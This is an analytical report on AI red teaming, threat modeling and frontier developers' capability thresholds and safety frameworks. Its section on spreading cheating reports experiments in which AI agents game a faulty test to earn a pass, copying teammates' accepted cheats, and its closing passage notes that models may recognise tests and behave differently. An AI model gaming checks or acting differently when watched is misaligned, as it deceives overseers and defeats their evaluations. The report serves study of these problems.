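Red teaming improves a system only if someone acts on the results, and even the military doesn't always do that. In 2018 GAO reviewed the cybersecurity of Pentagon weapons, using test reports and interviews with nine program offices, which it did not present as a representative sample. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, one program had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the new testers used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not implemented it, and they blamed the contractor. IEEE-USA InSight reported that other officials dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

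All six AI exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found harmful or risky behavior, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. A company can repair many flaws without canceling a release, but the organizers reported so little about their repairs that Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the repairs were adequate. They also noted that a company's own testers may never recommend stopping a release because of their conflicting interests, while outsiders may recommend it but usually can't enforce it. In the terms of the 1960s, an outside red team can have plenty of expertise and still lack a client able and willing to act.

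Secrecy makes this harder to check. Karger and Schell complained in 1974 that when testers broke into a computer, its managers were very reluctant to release the details. They argued that concealment would not stop a sophisticated attacker and could delay a proper solution. AI companies have a better case for some secrecy when millions of people can reach the model, but they could still disclose which risks they did not test.

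### What a clean result means

Suppose testers draw 10,000 questions at random from those that real users ask, and the chatbot answers all of them safely. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0003, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level the testers can rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.03 percent. If the chatbot is used 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure, which is as many uses as the chatbot gets in three days.

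Even this modest conclusion requires a representative sample, and red-team attempts are not one, because testers deliberately look where they expect trouble. If 10,000 skilled attempts to obtain dangerous drug recipes all fail, that is good evidence about drug recipes, probably better than 10,000 random questions would provide, but it is no evidence about eyesight.

Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many flaws they have both missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and six of these are found by both. The second team has found six of the first team's 40, or 15 percent. If it also found 15 percent of all the flaws, there are about 200 (30 ÷ 0.15), and the two teams have found only 64 of them. But if both teams go for the easy flaws, as the crowdworkers did, they will overlap more and the estimate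 will be too low.

The Pentagon's tests had a similar limitation. GAO warned that the department did not know the full scale of its weapons' flaws, partly because the tests had been limited in scope and sophistication. When a test finds few flaws, the system may be sound or the test may have been too limited to find more, so readers need to know what the testers tried.

### The case for cybersecurity practice

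Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of these problems come from ignoring what security specialists already know. They want AI red teaming to become a specialized branch of cybersecurity. Several of them work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Defense Department funded the paper. Three of them also helped write the critical 2024 study, so they know the weaknesses of AI red teaming well.

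A comparison of 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on the traditional kind found that none of the AI papers reported a planning stage with the system's owner, and none of the traditional papers reported an attack on an AI component. Its main argument is that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the model or the ordinary software around it, so a team that tests only the model may miss an unprotected database beside it. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what private teams do, but the two groups have things to learn from each other.

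Security teams also write rules of engagement before they start. These state what the testers may attack, what is off limits, what legal protection they have and when they may publish. One interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access after its tests generated harmful content. Such an agreement might well have prevented that. Security specialists also have a procedure for telling every affected company about a flaw before they publish it. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that let outsiders extract a model's training data. OpenAI patched it after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

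Opponents of the merger answer that AI differs too much from ordinary software and needs its own institutions for reporting flaws. Programmers can often fix a security hole with a small code change, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have tried for over a decade to defend classifiers against images that fool them, with little progress. Sinha and colleagues agree but reply that cybersecurity also deals with permanent flaws, including one in the design of modern processors. Specialists block the known ways of exploiting such a flaw and add other layers of defense so a single failure does less damage.

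Sinha and colleagues make a convincing case where there is an attacker, and most AI products now contain enough ordinary software that testing only the model is incomplete. They are less convincing about harm that involves no attacker. They recommend consulting psychologists if an exercise covers mental health, but a team that imitates adversaries may not think to include mental health. The Pentagon's uncorrected flaws also show that mature methods don't guarantee repairs.

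### Widening the team

In 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers tested large language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The organizers opened the exercise to people with no programming knowledge, including children. Gillespie and colleagues think it showed that such an exercise can include a wider range of people than most company teams do. Feffer and colleagues are more cautious about what short public exercises achieve, because participants could complete only one task and tended to choose risks that were easy to demonstrate.

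Smaller projects have widened the subject matter as well as the team. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one person who had run sessions in Spanish and Basque, using 22 categories of risk chosen in advance. Another interviewee had studied how members of an online forum tried to manipulate a chatbot, and afterward sorted their attempts into six types. Categories set in advance make results easier to compare but can miss unexpected harms. Sorting the results later can reveal those harms but depends more on the researcher's judgment.

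Wider participation has therefore produced more attempts and some new kinds of test. There is much less evidence that it has made the systems safer, because the published results are mostly counts of people and attempts rather than of failures that a company later fixed.

Red teaming can also be hard on the testers. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, compare it with content moderation, in which social media companies relied on poorly protected workers to look at disturbing material. They warn that asking people from marginalized groups to describe their own mistreatment can easily become exploitative. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, add that red-teamers have to play the abuser, for example by adopting the language of white supremacists. Some have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Nobody knows how common this is, and the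 crowdworkers in one Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. But provoking a model into insults may be most painful for the people best able to recognize them.

None of the six exercises gave a large group of ordinary people both open-ended instructions and plenty of time. Feffer and colleagues suggest trying this, with experts to help judge the answers. Participants would then have less reason to stop at the failures that are easiest to find, though the company would have to pay for many more hours of work.

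## What does threat modeling leave out?

Before a red team attacks a system, security specialists usually decide which attacks to try by using a threat model, which sets out who might do harm and how. AI developers use threat models in much the same way to choose which dangers to test for. In practice, threat modeling tends to assume that someone intends the harm, although its early documents allowed for accidents.

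### From shared computers to STRIDE

In 1967 the Pentagon was buying more and more time-sharing computers, which people often used from distant terminals. Until then it had protected secret files mainly by locking the computer away. That October its research agency set up a task force under Willis Ware of RAND, which published the results. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) sorted a computer's weaknesses into three groups: accidental disclosure, deliberate penetration and physical attack. A faulty circuit could show one user's data to another even without an attacker, so the task force told designers to guard against accidents as well as attacks. It acknowledged that the same problems had a "civil" side but dealt only with classified information. Few people outside defense could read the report, because the Pentagon kept it confidential until 1975 and RAND did not reissue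 it for wider use until 1979.

Microsoft later turned threat modeling into a routine for its product teams. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) named six kinds of threat whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing (posing as another user), tampering with data, repudiability (being able to deny what one did), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). According to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper appeared in an internal journal and was not public for over a decade. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system, and one of their examples is a user who accidentally deletes sensitive files. But they wrote the paper because computers had become attractive targets, and most of their examples involve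 an intruder.

### The five steps

If a shop keeps its customers' card numbers, those numbers are the asset. The adversary might be a distant hacker or a dishonest employee, and the route might be a stolen password or a flaw in the shop's website. The shop judges how likely each attack is and chooses a safeguard. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, listed Microsoft's options in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard protection, invent a new one, or accept the risk. The shop might do best to redesign its system so that it no longer stores the numbers.

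Analysts can start from the asset, the attacker or the software, and Microsoft started from the software. Its engineers drew a diagram, typically with 10 to 150 parts, of how data moved through a program, and checked each part for the STRIDE threats that tended to affect it. This suited people who were not security experts. Telling them to "think like an attacker" had meant nothing to many of them, and Shostack compared it to telling security experts to think like a professional chef.

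Estimating likelihood was the hardest step. Microsoft once added a scoring scheme called DREAD, but Shostack criticized it for using numbers without defining their scales, so that judgments looked like calculations. Likelihood is even harder to estimate for AI, because developers have no past AI-enabled epidemics to count, whereas a shop can find out how often thieves steal card numbers.

### How developers choose what to test

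The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its 2025 report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, describes two ways to begin threat modeling. Analysts can start with a disaster, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back to the tasks an AI model might help with. Or they can start with something a model can do and ask how people might misuse it or how it might cause harm by accident. They then consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and write scenarios detailed enough to guide tests.

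OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how these choices determine what a company measures. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could cause harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, out of reach with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In April 2025 three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The threat model for biological weapons includes a novice with basic technical training, so OpenAI needs to know whether a model would meaningfully help such a person. OpenAI also explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California and European rules, that it tests for the threats its threat modeling has identified.

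A danger that nobody put into the threat model is therefore unlikely to get a test. The blogger Zvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI does keep a second list of dangers to research until it can define or measure them better, which partly answers the objection. Published safety tests have a similar gap. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 percent tested only for known risks chosen in advance, while two looked for entirely unforeseen behavior.

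### A fraudster and a benefits agency

Two hypothetical cases show what a search for adversaries can miss. In one, a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam messages. In the other, a government agency's chatbot advises people on which benefits they can claim and sometimes tells eligible people that they don't qualify.

| Step | Scam messages | Wrong benefits advice |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Victims' savings | Income that eligible people could claim |
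| Adversary | The fraudster | – |
| Route | The fraudster asks for convincing messages and sends them out | Someone asks an honest question, believes the answer and never applies |
| Likelihood | Depends on how many fraudsters use the chatbot and how much it helps them | Depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how many people believe it |
| Safeguard | Refuse suspicious requests; close the accounts of people who send scams | Check answers against the rules; pass doubtful cases to staff |

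An analyst who begins by asking who would want to do harm will find the first case at once but may never think of the second. STRIDE doesn't help much either. Its "denial of service" category means making a system unavailable, so it doesn't cover someone who goes without a benefit while the chatbot is running. Starting from the asset gives the analyst a better chance of finding the second case, because losing the income is bad whoever or whatever causes it.

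The second harm may also be larger. Suppose fraudsters send 10 million messages, and the chatbot's better writing raises the share of recipients who pay from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. That makes 200 extra victims, who lose $400,000 if each pays $2,000. Suppose also that 300,000 eligible people ask the agency's chatbot about a benefit worth $3,000 a year. The chatbot wrongly turns away 2 percent of them, while the agency's staff would have turned away 1 percent, and half of the people turned away give up. The extra errors cost 1,500 people $4.5 million a year, about eleven times as much as the fraud.

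Different figures could reverse the result. If the fraudsters sent 200 million messages, their victims would lose $8 million. But the benefits chatbot would do less harm than the original 10 million messages only if its error rate exceeded the staff's by less than about 0.09 percentage points, which is a demanding standard.

The agency may also be slow to notice, because a person who believes the chatbot's wrong answer has no reason to complain, and unclaimed benefits make the agency's spending look better. Fraud victims, by contrast, often discover that their money is gone, and some call the police.

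### Cheating that spreads

Harm can also arise without an attacker among AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricking the test, but an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail.

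In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of agents who had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them, but they stayed in the record, and 34 percent of the agents who saw them still cheated.

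Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Cheating did not spread to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behavior that seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board. The strength of the effect is unclear, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

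### Is the model an adversary?

One way to fit such cases into a threat model is to treat the AI model itself as the adversary. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. Security specialists have long planned for insiders, and Ware's task force warned that sabotage by an enemy agent inside an organization could look accidental. A defender can prepare for such an agent without knowing its motive, which is useful when nobody is sure what drives a model's behavior.

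Treating the model as an adversary is useful for choosing safeguards. For example, limiting which files a model can change makes sense whether the danger is deception, imitation or an ordinary mistake. Treating it as an adversary is much less useful for finding causes, because an adversary's aims are stable, while the behavior of Vaid's agents depended heavily on their surroundings. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents that worked in teams, were not told this and had no earlier work to copy, four cheated.

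A company looking for a disloyal model would probably test each model by itself, find little cheating and leave the shared record unchanged. Changing how the agents worked together helped more. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when they stayed silent.

### Starting from losses

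System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, begins with the losses that people want to prevent. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the need for it with an incident in Washington state. A rental company's cars had an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. When ferries carried the parked cars, the devices disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices had all worked as their designers intended, and a threat model of car theft could easily have recommended them.

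STPA has four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses to prevent and on the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions. An action may be unsafe because the controller takes it when it shouldn't, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. An attack can be one reason, and *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (Young and Leveson, 2014) proposed using STPA for security as well.

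Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems. One, under development in the Netherlands, warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The losses they listed were injury to the baby or its death, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of privacy. Their diagrams covered the people who collect the data and build the model as well as the doctor who sees the alarm. Nobody in their scenarios means to harm the baby, but the data team might choose the wrong clinical measurements, or a doctor who doesn't understand an alarm might order the wrong test. The doctor officially makes the decision, but if the hospital requires doctors to use the system, the software may in effect control what they do.

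For the benefits chatbot, the analysis would start from eligible people going without income. The diagram would show that the agency hears nothing from people who believe a wrong answer and never apply. The agency could then contact a sample of people who asked about a benefit but did not claim it.

The evidence for STPA is encouraging but limited. Leveson and Thomas, who developed it, report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older safety methods found, plus others, at lower cost. Those methods are mostly used to find failing parts, so the comparisons don't show that STPA is better than threat modeling at finding attacks. Rismani and colleagues did not test whether their analysis made any patient safer. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and noted that the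 leading AI companies don't describe any structured hazard analysis in detail.

STPA also has military roots. Engineers first used the theory behind it on missile and early-warning systems in the 1950s and 1960s, so its advantage here is the question it starts with, not a civilian origin. It too has a hidden assumption, that someone will list the right losses. A benefits agency might list overpayments and forget the people who wrongly get nothing, which is another case of the criterion problem.

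The method also needs a specific use to analyze. Rismani and colleagues found the general use of image generators too vague, so they studied making storyboards for videos instead. STPA therefore suits the agency, which knows what its chatbot is for, better than it suits the developer of the underlying model, who can't foresee all the ways people will use the model.

### The case for a narrow focus

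Developers have reasons for concentrating on attackers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers' safety frameworks pay more attention to misuse than risk management in aviation does. It thinks the frameworks are most valuable for harm that is severe, credible, more likely with AI than with existing tools, and sudden or irreversible. An agency that gives wrong advice can correct it and pay people what it owes them, but an epidemic can't be undone. OpenAI says it deals with many lesser harms by other means and set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get enough attention. The frameworks also cover AI systems that escape their developers' control.

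Simple arithmetic supports giving catastrophes priority. An attack that did $200 billion of damage once every 44,000 years would cost about $4.5 million a year on average, as much as the benefits chatbot's errors. If 100 agencies had the same faulty chatbot, the attack would have to happen about once every 440 years to cost as much. Nobody knows the true frequency, but it would be reckless for a developer to take its few weapons experts off such risks to check benefits advice.

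This is a good argument about how developers should use their experts, but it doesn't mean that anyone else is looking for the other harms. The risk definition in OpenAI's governance framework, like New York's law, refers to $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If about 220 agencies used the same faulty chatbot, people would lose $1 billion a year across some 330,000 separate conversations, which a regulator might well not count as one incident. The agencies, which are saving the money, would then be responsible for finding the loss.

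## Can capability thresholds carry the decisions placed on them?

A threat model describes a danger, but a developer still has to decide how capable an AI model must be before that danger calls for stronger safeguards. Developers usually settle this in advance with if-then rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets a capability threshold at the point where a model could significantly help someone with only an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic can't test this by letting people build weapons, so it chooses safer tests as substitutes. If the model scores high enough, the company has to apply safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and better protection against theft of the model.

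Any step in this chain can fail. So far developers have had the most trouble with the tests, which are often inconclusive, and with safeguards that cost more than a company will pay on its own.

### Capability, risk and computing power

Developers and regulators can also set thresholds on computing power or on risk itself:

| Threshold on | What someone has to measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
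|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Operations used in training | Easy to count, even before training ends | A poor guide to what the model can do |
| Capability | Results of tests and trials | Closer to the danger | Ignores how many people would misuse the model |
| Risk | Likelihood and size of the harm | What the public cares about | Rare disasters provide almost no data |

The risk a model poses depends on how many people would misuse it, as well as on its capability. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to make a weapon, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a new model triples that chance. The frequency of attacks would rise from one a century to one every 33 years. If only ten people a year would try, it would rise from one attack in 10,000 years to one in about 3,300. The model is equally capable in both cases, so a developer that tests only its model can't tell them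 apart, even though the risk is a hundred times greater in the first.

Computing power works best as a signal to start testing. In 2024 Anthropic decided to repeat its full tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of post-training improvements. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by any gain in training efficiency. If a developer uses three times as many operations and each is three times as effective, effective compute grows ninefold. This measure accounts for better training methods, but it relies on the developer's own estimate of the efficiency gain.

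The computing thresholds in AI laws resemble American export controls on computers, which also count operations instead of judging what a buyer could do with the machine. In the 1990s officials had to raise the limit repeatedly because ordinary computers kept passing it. In 2022 the government restricted advanced chips partly by how fast they exchange data with each other. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers chips just slow enough to be allowed, and officials rewrote the rule the next year. AI laws will probably need repeated revision too. But a badly set threshold does less damage in an AI law, because a developer that crosses it mostly has to publish and report information, while an exporter may lose the sale. The export rules are easier to check, since an inspector can test a chip but usually has to rely on the developer's own records of a training run.

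### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and tied each level to what a model could do. It described the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined until the company knew more. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

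Anthropic soon found its own rules hard to follow exactly. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one subject, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin it had promised. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them. Staff would instead have to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. These changes are reasonable for a research team, but they make it much harder for an outsider to predict which result would trigger new safeguards.

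In May 2025 Anthropic began applying its third level of safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), in a review of the policy's first two and a half years, counted this as a success. The company had built more accurate filters to comply and found it could run them at a reasonable cost. It also gave the policy some credit for similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and for the laws that now require such documents. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the claim about the filters is credible because the policy gave staff a deadline and a reason to ask for resources.

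### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly didn't happen. Its models approached the thresholds without definitely passing them, a position the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, they now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But these tests don't show that the risk is high either, because a model can answer questions about biology without enabling a novice to do the laboratory work.

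A trial with people provides better evidence. It measures uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it, usually by means of a harmless task of similar difficulty. Suppose researchers assign 100 novices at random to two equal groups. Of the 50 who work without the model, 20 percent succeed, and of the 50 who use it, 30 percent do. The difference is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is

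√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.086.

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −7 to +27 points. The model may therefore have slightly reduced people's chance of success at the task or more than doubled it.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group. Showing that a model is safe can take even more people. If 20 percent of both groups of 50 had succeeded, the interval would run from −16 to +16 points, so a developer couldn't rule out a large uplift. The developer would need about 490 people in each group to rule out an uplift of more than 5 points, again assuming equal success rates.

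The company also has to decide what to do when the interval includes both harmless and dangerous values. After the first trial, it would release the model without further safeguards if it required proof of danger, but would add them if it required proof of safety. Its policy therefore has to state which proof it requires and how much uplift counts as significant. Otherwise, the company could use the same figures to justify either decision.

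Anthropic has supported an extensive laboratory trial of this kind and describes the results as still ambiguous. It adds that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A larger trial would produce a more precise result, but for a model that is even more out of date.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic applied safeguards to some models in the zone of ambiguity as a precaution, so uncertainty alone did not stop it from acting. Cost mattered more. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold and that, if it has, releasing it without safeguards would do an expected $1 billion of damage. Safeguards that prevent this damage are worth up to $300 million to society. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, it has a financial reason to spend no more than $30 million. Filters may well cost less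 than that, while a long pause would cost a leading developer far more.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the language that implied it would pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. It kept its existing safeguards but separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It made security against routine theft by leading states, RAND's fourth level, an industry recommendation. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

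*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. The incentive is strongest in the zone of ambiguity, where staff can honestly defend either answer.

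Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have alarmed governments in a way that no written report could. Other developers had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them too. They argued that if the company believed only collective action would work, it should be pressing harder for regulation. It could also have promised things that were easy to do alone, such as employing a minimum number of safety staff.

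Williams and Freund became more positive about the new policy after looking at it closely. The old promise was weaker than it seemed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcomed the risk reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. This is a reasonable defense of the new policy but a weaker defense of how Anthropic handled the old one. As Williams and Freund acknowledge, many people believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Even a doubtful promise would have made it more embarrassing to go ahead without the safeguards.

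Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, once it has a model that crosses its threshold for automating research:

| Other developers | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All that have one, or soon will, can show strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed to do so |
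| At least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises do not cover. But the case in the last row is the most worrying, and probably the most likely, since several companies are close together and can't easily check one another's safeguards.

### The threshold for automating research

AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger sooner, so Anthropic has a separate threshold for it. The company has changed the definition several times:

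| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, clarified to mean progress in AI's overall abilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | An observed or expected doubling that automation plausibly explains in large part and that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

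Under the current version, a company also crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.

The timing of the February change looks bad. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not meet the entry-level threshold, but admitted that showing this was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, which covered much of the case the lower threshold would have required, but it no longer promises to make that case for models at that level.

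In May, METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had used a survey of how staff worked with the models, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are poor at judging such things.

A doubling is also hard to measure. Anthropic defines it as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so a doubling means 81-fold (9 × 9) growth in a year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 means growth of about 76-fold instead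 of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI's overall abilities precisely enough for this difference to mean much.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. METR also made its own, broader estimate. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI was advancing at about twice its earlier pace, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. In Anthropic's example, that range means 17-fold to 729-fold growth in a year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed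 the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner quotes its explanation that it relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the declaration was about the pace of progress across several models, not about Mythos 5.2 alone.

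The declaration shows that a company will sometimes admit, even early, that it has crossed its own threshold. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic would have done so under the old policy. Crossing the threshold now commits Anthropic mainly to measures it had already planned, such as keeping and searching records of its AI development, security research and better internal red teaming. It must also submit its risk reports to outside review. A company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to disclose a known risk, and METR had published its findings five days before the declaration. Anthropic made it easier to declare honestly by reducing what a declaration required of it, but this also made the threshold less useful for stopping anything.

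Acting on forecasts allows an earlier response, because test results show an acceleration only after it has begun, but it gives outsiders less to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Competition thus discourages a pause and also keeps outsiders from seeing the evidence for one. In its roadmap, Anthropic accepts that rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on proposals about the speed of research itself.

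### How twelve frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. All twelve had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only reason these frameworks exist.

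The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did or whether the written measures would work. They predate Anthropic's February rewrite. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the developer that came third. Other rating groups place Google DeepMind well above Meta, while this assessment puts Meta slightly ahead. The exact ranking therefore matters less than the gaps that nearly all the frameworks share.

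No developer specified the maximum risk it would accept in terms of both likelihood and severity. None committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to bypass its filters. Most set their thresholds in terms like "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful, so even a perfect trial could not show whether a model had crossed them.

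The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had different strengths in this assessment:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Two, High and Critical | Usually one critical level for each danger |
| Harmful manipulation | Not among the tracked dangers | Included |
| Protection against theft | Detailed measures for High, but no clear standard for what is enough | RAND security levels matched to capabilities, with reasons |
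| Safeguards against misuse | Clear aims: resist attacks, monitor use, restrict access to vetted users | Measures it "may include" |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Halt further development at the Critical level | Weaker commitment |

The companies also measure the acceleration of research differently. OpenAI would cross one of its thresholds if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. If the rate of progress tripled at both companies, Anthropic could declare its threshold crossed while OpenAI remained well below this threshold. A regulator who knew only what the companies had declared might wrongly conclude that Anthropic's research was moving faster.

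xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides the clearest sign of the incentive that Williams and Freund describe. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. In August it published the final framework without the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed them, and the company may have had other reasons. But anyone relying on the draft would have expected xAI to respond to those test results.

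### Tests that shape what they measure

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that better tests alone can't solve these problems, because developers and models adapt to the tests. It starts from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 point that people who know how they will be assessed start to aim at the measure instead of the objective behind it. Volkswagen did this by installing software in its diesel cars that recognized an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer could do something similar on purpose. AI models can also recognize that they are being tested, and may behave differently even if nobody trained them to.

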